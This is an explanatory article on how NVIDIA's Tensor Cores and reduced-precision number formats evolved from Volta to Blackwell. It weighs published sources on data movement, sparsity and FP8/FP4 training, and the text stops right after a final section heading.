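# NVIDIA Tensor Cores and reduced-precision matrix arithmetic from Volta to Blackwell

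## What a Tensor Core computes and why NVIDIA built it

A Tensor Core is a circuit inside an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU) that multiplies two small matrices and adds the product to a running total, all in one instruction. NVIDIA introduced it in 2017 on the V100, a Volta-generation data-center GPU, and has included a version in every data-center generation since. Later versions are larger, and most accept numbers with fewer bits. The first version worked on 16-bit values, while the Blackwell version can work on values as small as 4 bits. The figures NVIDIA advertises for a chip's AI operations per second are for its Tensor Cores.

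### Why neural networks come down to matrix multiplication

An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, its weights form a 1,000 × 1,000 table, or matrix, and computing all the weighted sums means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs. In practice, a computer processes a batch of examples together so that it can fetch each weight from memory once and use it many times. The inputs then form a second matrix, and the computer multiplies the two matrices.

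*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that Google had in production in 2016, with five layers, 20 million weights and a batch of 200 examples. Each weight is multiplied once per example, so a single forward pass takes 4 billion multiplications and about as many additions. Training takes more arithmetic because each layer then needs roughly two further matrix products: one to carry the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how each weight should change. NVIDIA (2017) states in its V100 whitepaper that matrix multiplication is at the core of both training and inference, which means running a network after it has been trained.

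### What an ordinary GPU core does

GPUs started as hardware for 3D games. Dally, Keckler and Kirk's *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* dates the first GPU to 1999 and the launch of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs on GPUs, to 2006. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition, on two GeForce cards that had no matrix hardware.

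A GPU contains many copies of a streaming multiprocessor (SM), which holds arithmetic units, registers and a small fast memory. A GPU program runs as a very large number of threads, each working on its own data. The SM handles threads in groups of 32, called warps. The *Programming Model* chapter of NVIDIA's CUDA guide describes a model in which all 32 threads of a warp execute the same instruction at the same time.

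The main arithmetic instruction is the fused multiply-add, which takes a, b and c and returns a × b + c. It counts as two floating-point operations (2 FLOP). An ordinary core does one multiply-add per cycle for one thread. Each SM on the V100 has 64 such cores for 32-bit numbers, so together they finish 64 multiply-adds per cycle. The cores are split into four partitions of 16, so each partition needs two cycles to execute the instruction for all 32 threads of a warp, according to NVIDIA's *Volta Tuning Guide*.

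### D = A × B + C

A single Tensor Core on the V100 also does 64 multiply-adds per cycle. It computes

D = A × B + C

where all four letters stand for 4 × 4 matrices. To get the entry in row i and column j of D, the unit multiplies row i of A with column j of B, term by term, and adds the products to the matching entry of C:

d(i,j) = c(i,j) + a(i,1)·b(1,j) + a(i,2)·b(2,j) + a(i,3)·b(3,j) + a(i,4)·b(4,j)

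Suppose the row of A is (2, 0, 1, 3), the column of B is (1, 5, 4, 2) and the entry of C is 10. The products are 2, 0, 4 and 6, and adding them to 10 gives 22, the new entry in D. Each entry takes four multiply-adds, and D has 16 entries, so the operation takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP. In general, multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × N × K multiply-adds.

Adding C lets the hardware build large matrix products from 4 × 4 ones. Software cuts large matrices into small tiles, and each tile of the result is a sum of many tile products. To accumulate that sum, the D from each operation becomes the C of the next. A 16 × 16 product has 16 output tiles, each the sum of four tile products, so it takes 64 of these operations. NVIDIA first exposed the unit to CUDA programmers at this size, with a full warp working together on 16 × 16 matrices.

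Threads still load the inputs and store the results. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025), a history from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how this works on Volta. Threads first load pieces of A, B and C from the SM's shared memory into their registers, so that each thread holds a fragment of each matrix. The matrix instruction then reads those registers, runs on the Tensor Cores and writes the result back to registers, and the threads store it to shared memory. On Volta, one such instruction computes an 8 × 8 × 4 product, which is four of the 4 × 4 operations, using data held by eight threads. Most people who train networks never write this code, because NVIDIA's matrix and neural-network libraries include it.

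### The numbers that go in and the total that comes out

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits after a leading 1. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa encodes the 0.625.

The exponent bits set the range, meaning how large or small a number can get, while the mantissa bits set the precision, meaning how close together neighbouring numbers lie. A format can have a wide range but low precision, or the reverse.

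| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00006 | about 0.001 |

FP16, or half precision, uses half the memory of FP32 and needs much smaller multipliers. It loses a little over half the mantissa bits and nearly all of the range. The smaller range causes problems in training, where some values are tiny, so software has to rescale them.

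The lost precision matters most in the running total. If you start from zero in FP16 and repeatedly add 1, the total stops at 2,048, because from there upward FP16 can hold only even numbers, and 2,049 rounds back down. In FP32, the total doesn't stop until it passes 16 million. A weighted sum in a neural network can easily have thousands of terms. Because they differ in sign and size, the damage is usually milder than in this example, but small contributions can still be lost when added to a large total.

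The V100's Tensor Core takes A and B in FP16 and can keep the accumulator, the running total in C and D, in either FP16 or FP32. The multiplication is exact because an FP16 number has 11 significant bits, counting the leading 1, so the product of two has at most 22, and FP32 has room for 24. Rounding starts when the unit adds the products, which it does at the higher precision. Patel and Chen connect this design with NVIDIA's mixed-precision training technique, which had been used to train models on FP16 inputs without losing accuracy.

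### The energy argument

A matrix instruction does the same arithmetic as 64 ordinary multiply-adds, and Patel and Chen attribute its advantage to energy. They say a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (pJ) to issue an instruction but only 1.5 pJ to do a half-precision multiply-add, so issuing the instruction takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Doing far more arithmetic per instruction reduces the overhead for each operation.

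The figures come from *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference by Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. Dally (2023) defines the 30 pJ as the energy needed to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands, so it covers more than issuing the instruction. He compares four instructions: the half-precision multiply-add, a dot product of four pairs of numbers, the Tensor Core's half-precision matrix instruction, and the integer matrix instruction that came a generation later. The last two columns below are calculated from the 30 pJ.

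| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead, as Dally states it | 30 pJ relative to the arithmetic | 30 pJ as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four-way dot product | 6 pJ | 500% | 500% | 83% |
| FP16 matrix | 110 pJ | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Integer matrix | 160 pJ | 16% | 19% | 16% |

Dally's percentages seem to use two different bases. The first two divide the overhead by the energy of the arithmetic, and the last two are close to the overhead's share of the total. This makes the drop from 2,000% to 22% look slightly steeper than it is. As a share of total energy, overhead falls from 95% to about 21%. If the matrix instruction is counted as 128 FLOP, as Dally and colleagues do in their history of the GPU, total energy falls from about 16 pJ per FLOP to about 1.1. The arithmetic itself does not use less energy per operation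 (110 pJ over 64 multiply-adds is 1.7 pJ each), so the whole saving comes from the overhead.

The absolute numbers are less reliable because they describe a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, while the V100 was made on a 12-nanometre one. Dally also reused them unchanged in later slides for the National Academies that include a Blackwell chip.

The 30 pJ is probably the overhead for each thread rather than for a whole warp, the group of 32 threads over which a GPU spreads each instruction. In the same talk, Dally puts one 32-bit read from a small on-chip memory at 5 pJ. A multiply-add needs three operands, so those reads alone could account for half of the 30 pJ. If the 30 pJ covered a whole warp, the 32 multiply-adds would use 48 pJ, the overhead would be about 60% rather than 2,000%, and most of the reason for a matrix instruction would disappear.

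The matrix form helps most by reducing operand fetches. The 4 × 4 operation needs only the 48 numbers in A, B and C, because it uses each entry of A and B four times, whereas 64 separate multiply-adds would read 192 numbers. This reduction does not depend on the exact number of picojoules each step uses.

### From Google's TPU to the V100

Google built matrix hardware before NVIDIA did. In 2013 its engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centers. They designed, built and deployed a dedicated chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months, and it was in use by 2015. Its main component is a single grid of 256 × 256 multiply-add units for 8-bit integers, which can perform 92 trillion operations per second at 700 MHz.

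Jouppi and colleagues measured the TPU at 15 to 30 times the inference speed of the NVIDIA K80 GPU and the Intel server processor that Google was using at the time. The K80 was a fairly weak baseline because Google ran it without its boost clock, at a peak of 2.8 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) per die, and strict response-time limits kept it from processing large batches.

The first TPU did only inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. Eight-bit integers were usually precise enough to run a trained network, but virtually all training at the time used floating point. NVIDIA therefore still had the training market, and it had seen from the TPU what matrix hardware could do. NVIDIA's version used floating-point inputs and consisted of 640 small units spread through an otherwise programmable GPU instead of one large grid.

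It is less clear whether the TPU prompted the Tensor Core. Patel and Chen describe the two events in sequence but don't document a link. They also write that NVIDIA added the unit only "a handful of months" before tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. This is plausible, but they cite no source for it. The story may well come from inside NVIDIA, since they thank Jonah Alben, the company's head of GPU engineering, and Ian Buck, the inventor of CUDA, for background on the Tensor Core designs.

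NVIDIA's aims for the chip are better documented. AIwire (2017) reported that at the launch in May 2017, Alben called the V100 a domain-specific chip, which could run games but was meant for AI and scientific computing. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told the same audience that nobody could make a larger chip with the lithography of the day. The V100 was already at that limit, at 815 square millimetres, so any area NVIDIA gave to Tensor Cores had to come from something else on the chip.

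### Working out the V100's peak

The V100's headline number follows from its parts, which NVIDIA lists in the whitepaper:

- 8 Tensor Cores × 128 FLOP = 1,024 FLOP per SM per cycle
- 1,024 × 80 SMs = 81,920 FLOP per cycle for the chip
- 81,920 × 1.53 billion cycles per second ≈ 125 TFLOP/s

At the launch, NVIDIA (2017) had advertised 120 teraFLOPS. The difference from the later figure is due entirely to clock speed. The calculation in PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* uses the same 81,920 FLOP per cycle at 1,455 MHz and gets 119 teraFLOPS.

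The same calculation for the ordinary 32-bit cores gives 64 cores × 2 FLOP × 80 SMs × 1.53 GHz, or 15.7 TFLOP/s. The Tensor Cores gave the V100 eight times the peak throughput of its FP32 cores, but only for matrix multiplication where FP16 inputs were adequate.

Reaching a peak of this kind requires every Tensor Core to start a new matrix operation on every cycle, with its operands already in place. Real training falls well short of that and includes steps other than matrix multiplication. The V100's peak was about 12 times the FP32 peak of its predecessor, the P100, but at launch NVIDIA claimed a 2.4-times speedup for training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.

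## How the hardware changed from Turing to Blackwell

As Tensor Cores got faster, it became harder to keep them supplied with operands, and Patel and Chen's history focuses on this problem. They argue that moving data takes more resources than doing arithmetic on it. By their account, NVIDIA therefore made each Tensor Core larger, so that it could do more work with each number it fetched, and gradually moved the operands out of the registers.

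The history is an article in an industry newsletter, written with help from NVIDIA's engineers and several outside GPU programmers. Their help makes it a good guide to how the hardware works and to how NVIDIA's engineers explain their choices, but weaker evidence that the explanations are right. It tells NVIDIA to stop quoting throughput figures that assume sparsity, so it isn't marketing for the company. The last part, on how programming models changed, is behind a paywall.

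### Why bigger matrices need less data per operation

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds, or 2n³ FLOP. The data consists of three matrices with n² numbers each. If n doubles, the arithmetic grows eightfold and the data only fourfold.

An FP16 number takes two bytes, so a chip that reads two n × n matrices once and writes their product once moves 6n² bytes. The multiplication takes 2n³ FLOP, so its arithmetic intensity, the ratio of FLOP to bytes moved, is 2n³ / 6n² = n/3. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, the V100 can do about 139 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. With n = 8,192, the intensity is 2,730 and arithmetic limits the speed. If one matrix shrinks to 8,192 × 128, the intensity drops to 124 and memory limits the speed. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector does less than 1 FLOP per byte,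 so the Tensor Cores are idle nearly all the time.

The same reasoning applies to a single instruction. An M × N × K instruction does 2MNK FLOP on (M + N) × K input numbers. In FP16 that is MN / (M + N) FLOP per byte of input, and K cancels out. An instruction that covers a larger tile of the result therefore needs fewer bytes of input per FLOP.

### Turing and Ampere

Turing added 8-bit and 4-bit integers (INT8 and INT4), which suit inference better than training. Patel and Chen write that new methods made INT4 useful for serving language models only four years later, but by then NVIDIA had left it out of Hopper's new matrix instruction.

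Ampere's A100 has four Tensor Cores per SM, down from eight in the V100, but each does 512 FLOP per cycle instead of 128. All 32 threads of a warp now work together on one matrix operation, up from eight on Volta. Patel and Chen already mention warp-wide operations under Turing, while NVIDIA's *Warp-Level MMA Instructions Programming Guide* dates the modern family of these instructions to Ampere. Instructions in that family keep the inputs and the running total in registers.

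This made registers scarce. On Volta, data copied from main memory to shared memory also had to pass through registers, so copying competed with the matrix instructions for register space. Ampere introduced a copy instruction that writes straight to shared memory. The copy is asynchronous, so threads can start it and keep computing while the data arrives.

### Hopper

Hopper made the matrix instruction asynchronous and spread it over four warps, or 128 threads. The largest FP16 version covers a 64 × 256 tile of the result. The instruction reads B directly from shared memory and A from either shared memory or registers, and keeps the running total in registers.

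Patel and Chen trace the asynchronous design to a short delay in earlier chips. The hardware locked the registers that a matrix instruction was using, so the next tile couldn't load until the instruction had finished with them. The delay mattered little at first, but as Tensor Cores became faster, it began to limit performance noticeably. On Hopper, the software has to track which operations have finished. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, the manual for its GPU instruction set, classifies reading a result without first waiting for it as undefined behaviour.

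The other main addition was the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a copying unit in each SM. One thread requests a whole block of data and the TMA computes the addresses, whereas the older copy instruction needed many threads to each compute addresses and request small pieces. The TMA can also send one block to several SMs at once, which avoids fetching the same data repeatedly.

### Blackwell

The running total still took up a lot of register space on Hopper. A 64 × 256 tile in FP32 occupies 64 KB, a quarter of an SM's registers, or 128 registers in each of the 128 threads. Blackwell puts the total in a new store called Tensor Memory. Each SM has 256 KB of it, as much as its entire register file, arranged as 128 rows by 512 columns of 32-bit cells. Patel and Chen explain that the running total got this space because, in a simple tiled multiplication, the hardware reads and rewrites it at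 every step but fetches each tile of A and B only once.

Because threads no longer hold any part of the matrices, a single thread can launch the whole operation. Two neighbouring SMs can also work as a pair on a tile of up to 256 × 256. Each SM keeps half the rows of A and of the result, loads half of B, and gets the other half of B from its partner.

Patel and Chen say this sharing effectively doubles Blackwell's shared memory, which is no larger than Hopper's. That estimate looks too high, because the SMs share only B. For a 256 × 256 × 16 operation in FP16, an SM working alone would need 4 KB of A and 8 KB of B. In a pair, each SM needs 4 KB of each, so the total per SM falls from 12 KB to 8 KB, and shared memory is effectively 1.5 times as large.

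Tensor Memory also makes programming harder. Software has to reserve columns in advance, in powers of two, and release them before it ends. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels, and a Native Blackwell Backward* (2026) describes a failure in the official training code for Mamba-3, a neural-network design. At the normal performance setting, the compiler requests 544 columns, but the hardware has 512. Compilation fails, and the program falls back to a path that is 38.7 times slower, according to a bug report. That report attributes the slowdown to a different compiler error. The paper's attempts to reproduce that error failed, so the column limit may not explain all of the slowdown.

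The changes also broke compatibility. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that programmers had to rewrite Hopper's matrix kernels (programs that run on the GPU) for Blackwell, whereas Blackwell's kernels can run on its successor, Rubin.

| Generation | Threads per operation | Location of A and B | Location of running total | Dense FP16 FLOP per SM per cycle | FLOP per byte of input, largest FP16 tile |
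|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 8 | Registers | Registers | 1,024 | 4 |
| Ampere | 32 | Registers | Registers | 2,048 | 5 |
| Hopper | 128 | A in registers or shared memory, B in shared memory | Registers | 4,096 | 51 |
| Blackwell | 1 to launch | A in shared or Tensor Memory, B in shared memory | Tensor Memory | 8,192 | 128 (pair of SMs) |

The last column gives MN / (M + N) for each instruction shape. By this measure, Ampere hardly improved on Volta, and nearly all the gain came with Hopper and Blackwell. The data-movement argument therefore explains Hopper's and Blackwell's instructions better than Ampere's, although Ampere's new copy instruction fits it.

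NVIDIA enlarged its Tensor Cores instead of adding more of them, as Patel and Chen say. Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the chip, has 640 Tensor Cores in 160 SMs, or four per SM, according to NVIDIA. At that ratio, the standard B200's 148 SMs hold 592, fewer than the V100's 640. Each B200 Tensor Core does 2,048 FLOP per cycle in FP16, 16 times as many as a V100 Tensor Core.

### The cost of larger units

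Large units waste work when matrices don't fit them. NVIDIA's guide distinguishes two effects. Tile quantization occurs when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles. With tiles 128 columns wide, a result with 136 columns needs a second column of tiles, in which only 8 of the 128 columns hold useful data. Wave quantization occurs when the tiles don't divide evenly among the SMs. The A100 has 108 SMs, so if each handles one tile at a time, 108 tiles take one round. Increasing the number of tiles by about 8%, to 117, roughly doubles the running time because the nine extra tiles need a second round, which leaves the other 99 SMs idle.

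Patel and Chen appear to have swapped the names "tile quantization" and "wave quantization". They link tile quantization to having many cores and wave quantization to having large ones, although their definition of wave quantization matches NVIDIA's. The mistake doesn't affect their practical conclusion that larger units get lower utilization on small matrices.

### Testing the argument on real chips

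*Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* (Chen and Patel, 2026) provides the most direct test, timing individual instructions on B200s lent by two cloud companies. Chen and Patel published their code, so others can repeat the measurements.

One of their examples is an FP16 instruction of shape 128 × 64 × 16 with both inputs in shared memory:

- A takes 4,096 bytes and B takes 2,048. Shared memory delivers 128 bytes per cycle, so loading them takes 48 cycles.
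- The arithmetic is 262,144 FLOP. At 8,192 FLOP per cycle, it takes 32 cycles.

The Tensor Cores in the SM are therefore idle a third of the time. (The article's formula uses 16,384 FLOP per cycle, but its answer of 32 cycles requires 8,192.) If the tile is 128 columns wide instead of 64, loading and arithmetic both take 64 cycles, and the measured throughput reaches the peak at about that width. When A is in Tensor Memory, only B has to come from shared memory, and throughput is close to the peak for narrow tiles too.

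This is strong evidence for Patel and Chen's argument as it applies within an SM, because the arithmetic is the same in both cases and only the location of A changes. Results from pairs of SMs also support the argument. For narrow tiles with both inputs in shared memory, two SMs working together were more than twice as fast as one, because each had to load only half of B.

Tile height also affects throughput. On a single SM, instructions with 64-row tiles never exceeded 50% of the peak, while those with 128-row tiles came close to 100%. According to NVIDIA's manual, the 64-row version uses only half the datapath.

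These results come from tests with 256 to 1,024 matrix instructions in flight (started but not finished). Chen and Patel say real kernels usually have one to four. With four, throughput reached at most 78% to 80% of the peak, so a kernel can lose about a fifth of peak throughput even when its data is in the right place.

The long delay in fetching data from main memory is a different problem. On the B200, Ampere-style copying reached its limit of about 6.6 TB/s when each SM had 32 KB of requested data still in transit. Across 148 SMs, that is nearly 5 MB, which takes about 0.7 microseconds to transfer at that rate. The B200 also has two dies, and reaching cache on the far one adds roughly 300 cycles. These figures support Patel and Chen's explanation that shared memory grew in most generations, while the register file stayed the same size, because faster Tensor Cores need a larger buffer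 to cover the wait.

*When and Why to Use TMA* (2026) compares the TMA with the older copy instruction on matrix multiplication. The TMA's median speedup was 1.24 times on the H100 and 2.12 times on the B200, where it was faster in 320 of 324 tests and tied in the other four. The paper's main explanation for the increase is that Tensor Core throughput per SM doubled while the older instruction still went through the same per-thread machinery. The bottleneck on the B200 was issuing the copies, and none of the tests there used up the main memory's bandwidth. The older instruction is still useful for small transfers. Chen and Patel found that it had slightly lower latency when less than 12 KB was in flight.

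The academic measurements are harder to rely on. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, found that the B200 reached at least 96% of its peak in every format they tested. Compared with the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, it was 1.85 times as fast at training ResNet-50 and 1.55 times as fast at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. But they report 1,515 TFLOP/s for the H200 in FP16, about one and a half times its dense peak of roughly 990, so the 1.27-fold advantage they report for the B200 in matrix arithmetic is too low.

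Their instruction timings have a similar problem. For Hopper, they measured 128 cycles for a 64 × 256 × 16 operation, which gives exactly the 4,096 FLOP per cycle in the table. For Blackwell, they report about 11 cycles regardless of size. But a 256 × 256 × 16 operation takes 2.1 million FLOP, which two SMs at full speed need 128 cycles to complete, so the 11 cycles are probably the time it takes to launch the instruction. Chen and Patel found that latency rises with tile width, which is much more consistent with the peak throughput.

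None of these tests isolates the energy used to move data. Patel and Chen suggest that Tensor Memory saves power because it is closer to the Tensor Cores. That is plausible, but they give no measurement for it.

### Structured sparsity

Ampere also introduced 2:4 structured sparsity, which lets the hardware skip arithmetic on zero weights. Two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, and the hardware stores only the other two, along with a 2-bit position for each.

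Suppose the four weights are (0.9, 0.1, −0.7, 0.2) and the inputs are (2, 5, 1, 4). The full weighted sum is 1.8 + 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.4. Pruning the two weights with the smallest magnitudes leaves 0.9 and −0.7 in positions 0 and 2. The Tensor Core selects the matching inputs, 2 and 1, and computes 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1. This takes half the multiplications, and in FP16 the weights and their positions take 36 bits instead of 64. Because pruning can change the result this much, developers usually retrain a pruned network so the remaining weights compensate.

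For 4-bit floating-point numbers, Blackwell uses a pairwise 4:8 pattern. The hardware divides eight neighbouring weights into four pairs and keeps two whole pairs. In the example, 0.9 and 0.1 form one pair and −0.7 and 0.2 another. Keeping both large weights would mean also keeping the two small ones and setting the next four weights to zero. Patel and Chen think NVIDIA chose pairs because a 4-bit value is smaller than a byte. The pairwise rule allows only 6 patterns for eight weights, compared with 36 under 2:4.

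Patel and Chen cite microbenchmarks in which single sparse instructions reached the promised speedup of about 2 times on both Ampere (for large shapes) and Hopper. They say that complete sparse matrix-multiplication kernels on Hopper fall far short of that, but they don't give a figure. They attribute this to the difficulty of pruning without losing accuracy, poorly optimized code in NVIDIA's sparse library, and the chip's power limit. The accuracy problem wouldn't make a kernel slow, though it is a reason not to use a sparse one.

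It is also their main explanation for why most AI labs ignore the feature. Labs can instead cut costs by storing weights in fewer bits or by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Patel and Chen knew of no model that had gained speed from sparsity in 8-bit or 4-bit formats without losing accuracy. They make exceptions for Chinese labs and some experiments at Meta. A year later Ibarra and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, wrote that "nobody used it" because it meant pruning and retraining the model. Rubin can instead apply the 2:4 pattern to activations, the values that pass between layers, while the model is running. This avoids the retraining, but as of July 2026 NVIDIA had published no data on how much accuracy is lost.

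## Number formats from 16 bits to 4 and what training tolerates

Labs that ignored sparsity have readily adopted shorter number formats. These formats use less memory and circuit area but have less range, less precision or both. This loss harms training more than inference, because rounding errors in one training step change the weights that every later step starts from.

| Format | First data-center Tensor Cores | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Step just above 1 |
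|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Volta | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00006 | about 0.001 |
| TF32 | Ampere | 1 / 8 / 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 0.001 |
| BF16 | Ampere | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | Hopper | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | about 0.016 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | Hopper | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | about 0.00006 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | Blackwell | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

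### FP16, TF32 and BF16

The main problem with FP16 is its narrow range. Gradients, the values that determine how much each weight changes, are often tiny, and FP16 rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Mixed Precision Training* with loss scaling. The loss measures a network's error, and the backward pass computes every gradient from it by repeated multiplication. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 therefore makes every gradient 1,024 times larger. A gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which FP16 would round to zero, becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which it can store. The software divides the gradients by 1,024 in FP32 before it updates the weights. One object-detection network diverged without loss scaling (its loss rose instead of falling) but matched FP32 accuracy with a factor of only 8.

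Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues also kept a master copy of the weights in FP32. If a weight is 1 and each update is 0.0001, every sum rounds back to 1 in FP16, so the weight never changes. In the FP32 copy, the updates add up. Training in narrower formats still generally relies on a copy like this.

TF32 and BF16 keep the 8 exponent bits of FP32, so they don't need loss scaling. With TF32, a program stores FP32 numbers, and the Tensor Core shortens their mantissas from 23 bits to 10 before multiplying. Old FP32 code can use TF32 without changes, but the format saves no memory. BF16, which Google developed for its TPUs, is roughly FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off. The gaps between its values are eight times as wide as in FP16, but training tolerates this better than FP16's narrower range. BF16 became the usual format for training language models and is the baseline in most of the tests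 below.

### FP8 and Hopper's accumulator

Eight bits are too few for both good range and good precision, so Hopper supports two versions of FP8, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which vary more in size. Both usually need scaling, so the software gives each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) its own scaling factor, chosen so that the largest value fits.

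The running total can also lose precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) found that Hopper's FP8 instructions keep only about 14 bits in the accumulator, although they output FP32. Repeatedly adding 1 to such a total would stall at about 16,000, not at about 16 million as it would in full FP32. In DeepSeek's test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 terms, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

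DeepSeek addressed this by keeping the sums on the Tensor Cores short. After every 128 products, or four matrix instructions, the software moves the partial sum to the SM's ordinary cores, which add it to a total in full FP32. A sum of 4,096 terms is then split into 32 short sums. This takes extra instructions, but one group of warps can do the additions while another uses the Tensor Cores.

The ordinary cores also apply scale factors at this point, which let DeepSeek use many more scale factors. It gave each run of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale, which made E4M3 usable even for gradients. In trials with models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

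### Block scaling and the two 4-bit formats

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. With one scale for a whole tensor, every value smaller than 1/24 of the largest would round to zero. Block scaling gives each small group of values its own scale, so a large value affects only the scale of its own group.

Blackwell supports two such formats. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses one 8-bit scale per block of 32 values, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in E4M3, which can also represent values between powers of two, such as 0.6875. Because E4M3 has a narrow range, NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole tensor. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per value including the block scales, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*. By the same calculation, MXFP4 takes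 4.25.

The Tensor Core applies the block scales itself. For a block a₁…a₁₆ with scale s and a block b₁…b₁₆ with scale t, it computes

s × t × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₆b₁₆)

and adds the result to a total in higher precision. The tensor scales come in at the end.

Suppose the largest value in a block is 4.2, another value is 0.3, and the tensor scale is 1. The ideal block scale is 4.2 / 6 = 0.7, which would map 4.2 exactly to 6.

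| | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scale | 0.6875 | 1 |
| 4.2 becomes | 4.125 | 4 |
| 0.3 becomes | about 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Values round to zero below | about 0.17 | 0.25 |

In NVFP4, the scale for this block is 0.6875. Dividing 4.2 by it gives slightly over 6, so the result clips to 6 and decodes to 6 × 0.6875 = 4.125. The smaller value, 0.3, scales to 0.3 / 0.6875 = 0.44, which rounds to 0.5 and decodes to 0.34. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, and the nearest are 0.5 and 1. A scale of 0.5 would clip 4.2 to 3, so the software rounds the scale up to 1.

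NVFP4's finer scale helps some blocks more than others. If the largest value in a block is 6, both formats use a scale of 1 and round identically. If it is just above 3, MXFP4 still needs a scale of 1, which leaves 4 and 6 unused. MXFP4 blocks are also twice as long, so more values share a scale with any outlier.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares the formats on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. Training in MXFP4 took 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4. NVIDIA had developed the training method around NVFP4, its own format, which may account for part of the difference.

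### NVIDIA's recipe for 4-bit training

Converting a trained model to NVFP4 lowers its accuracy only a little. When NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accuracy fell by 1% or less on key language tasks. Training in NVFP4 is much harder. NVIDIA's models diverged early when every linear layer used the format without further measures, and the company's 2025 training recipe adds four such measures.

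About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in higher precision. In NVIDIA's main test, on a 12B model, these were the linear layers in the first two and last eight of 62 blocks. The attention arithmetic, embeddings, output layer and master weights also stay in BF16 or FP32. "4-bit training" therefore means only that the inputs to most of the large matrix products have 4 bits.

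Random Hadamard transforms spread outliers across a group of values. The software flips the signs of some values at random, then multiplies each group of 16 by a fixed matrix whose entries differ only in sign. With groups of four and no sign flips, (12, 1, 0, −1) becomes (6, 6, 7, 5). If H is the transform, then (AH)(HᵀB) = AB, so transforming both inputs leaves the exact product unchanged and affects only the rounding. NVIDIA uses the transforms only in the product that computes weight gradients. On a 1.2B-parameter model, using them in the forward pass or for activation gradients made the loss worse.

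The backward pass uses each weight matrix transposed, so blocks that ran along rows now run along columns, and the same weight can round to two different values. In the block above, 0.3 became 0.34. If the largest value in its column block were 0.6, the same weight would become 0.30. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different network from the one that produced the output. Two-dimensional scaling avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, though 256 weights must then share it.

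Ordinary rounding always turns a scaled gradient of 0.1 into 0, so a weight that gets many such gradients never moves. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 20% of the time and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. Individual errors are larger but tend to cancel over many values. NVIDIA uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, because the 1.2B model diverged when NVIDIA also applied it to weights or activations.

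To check that all four parts matter, NVIDIA took the 12B model after 3.43 trillion tokens of training and weakened or removed one part at a time. Each change increased the loss.

### How close NVIDIA's 4-bit runs come

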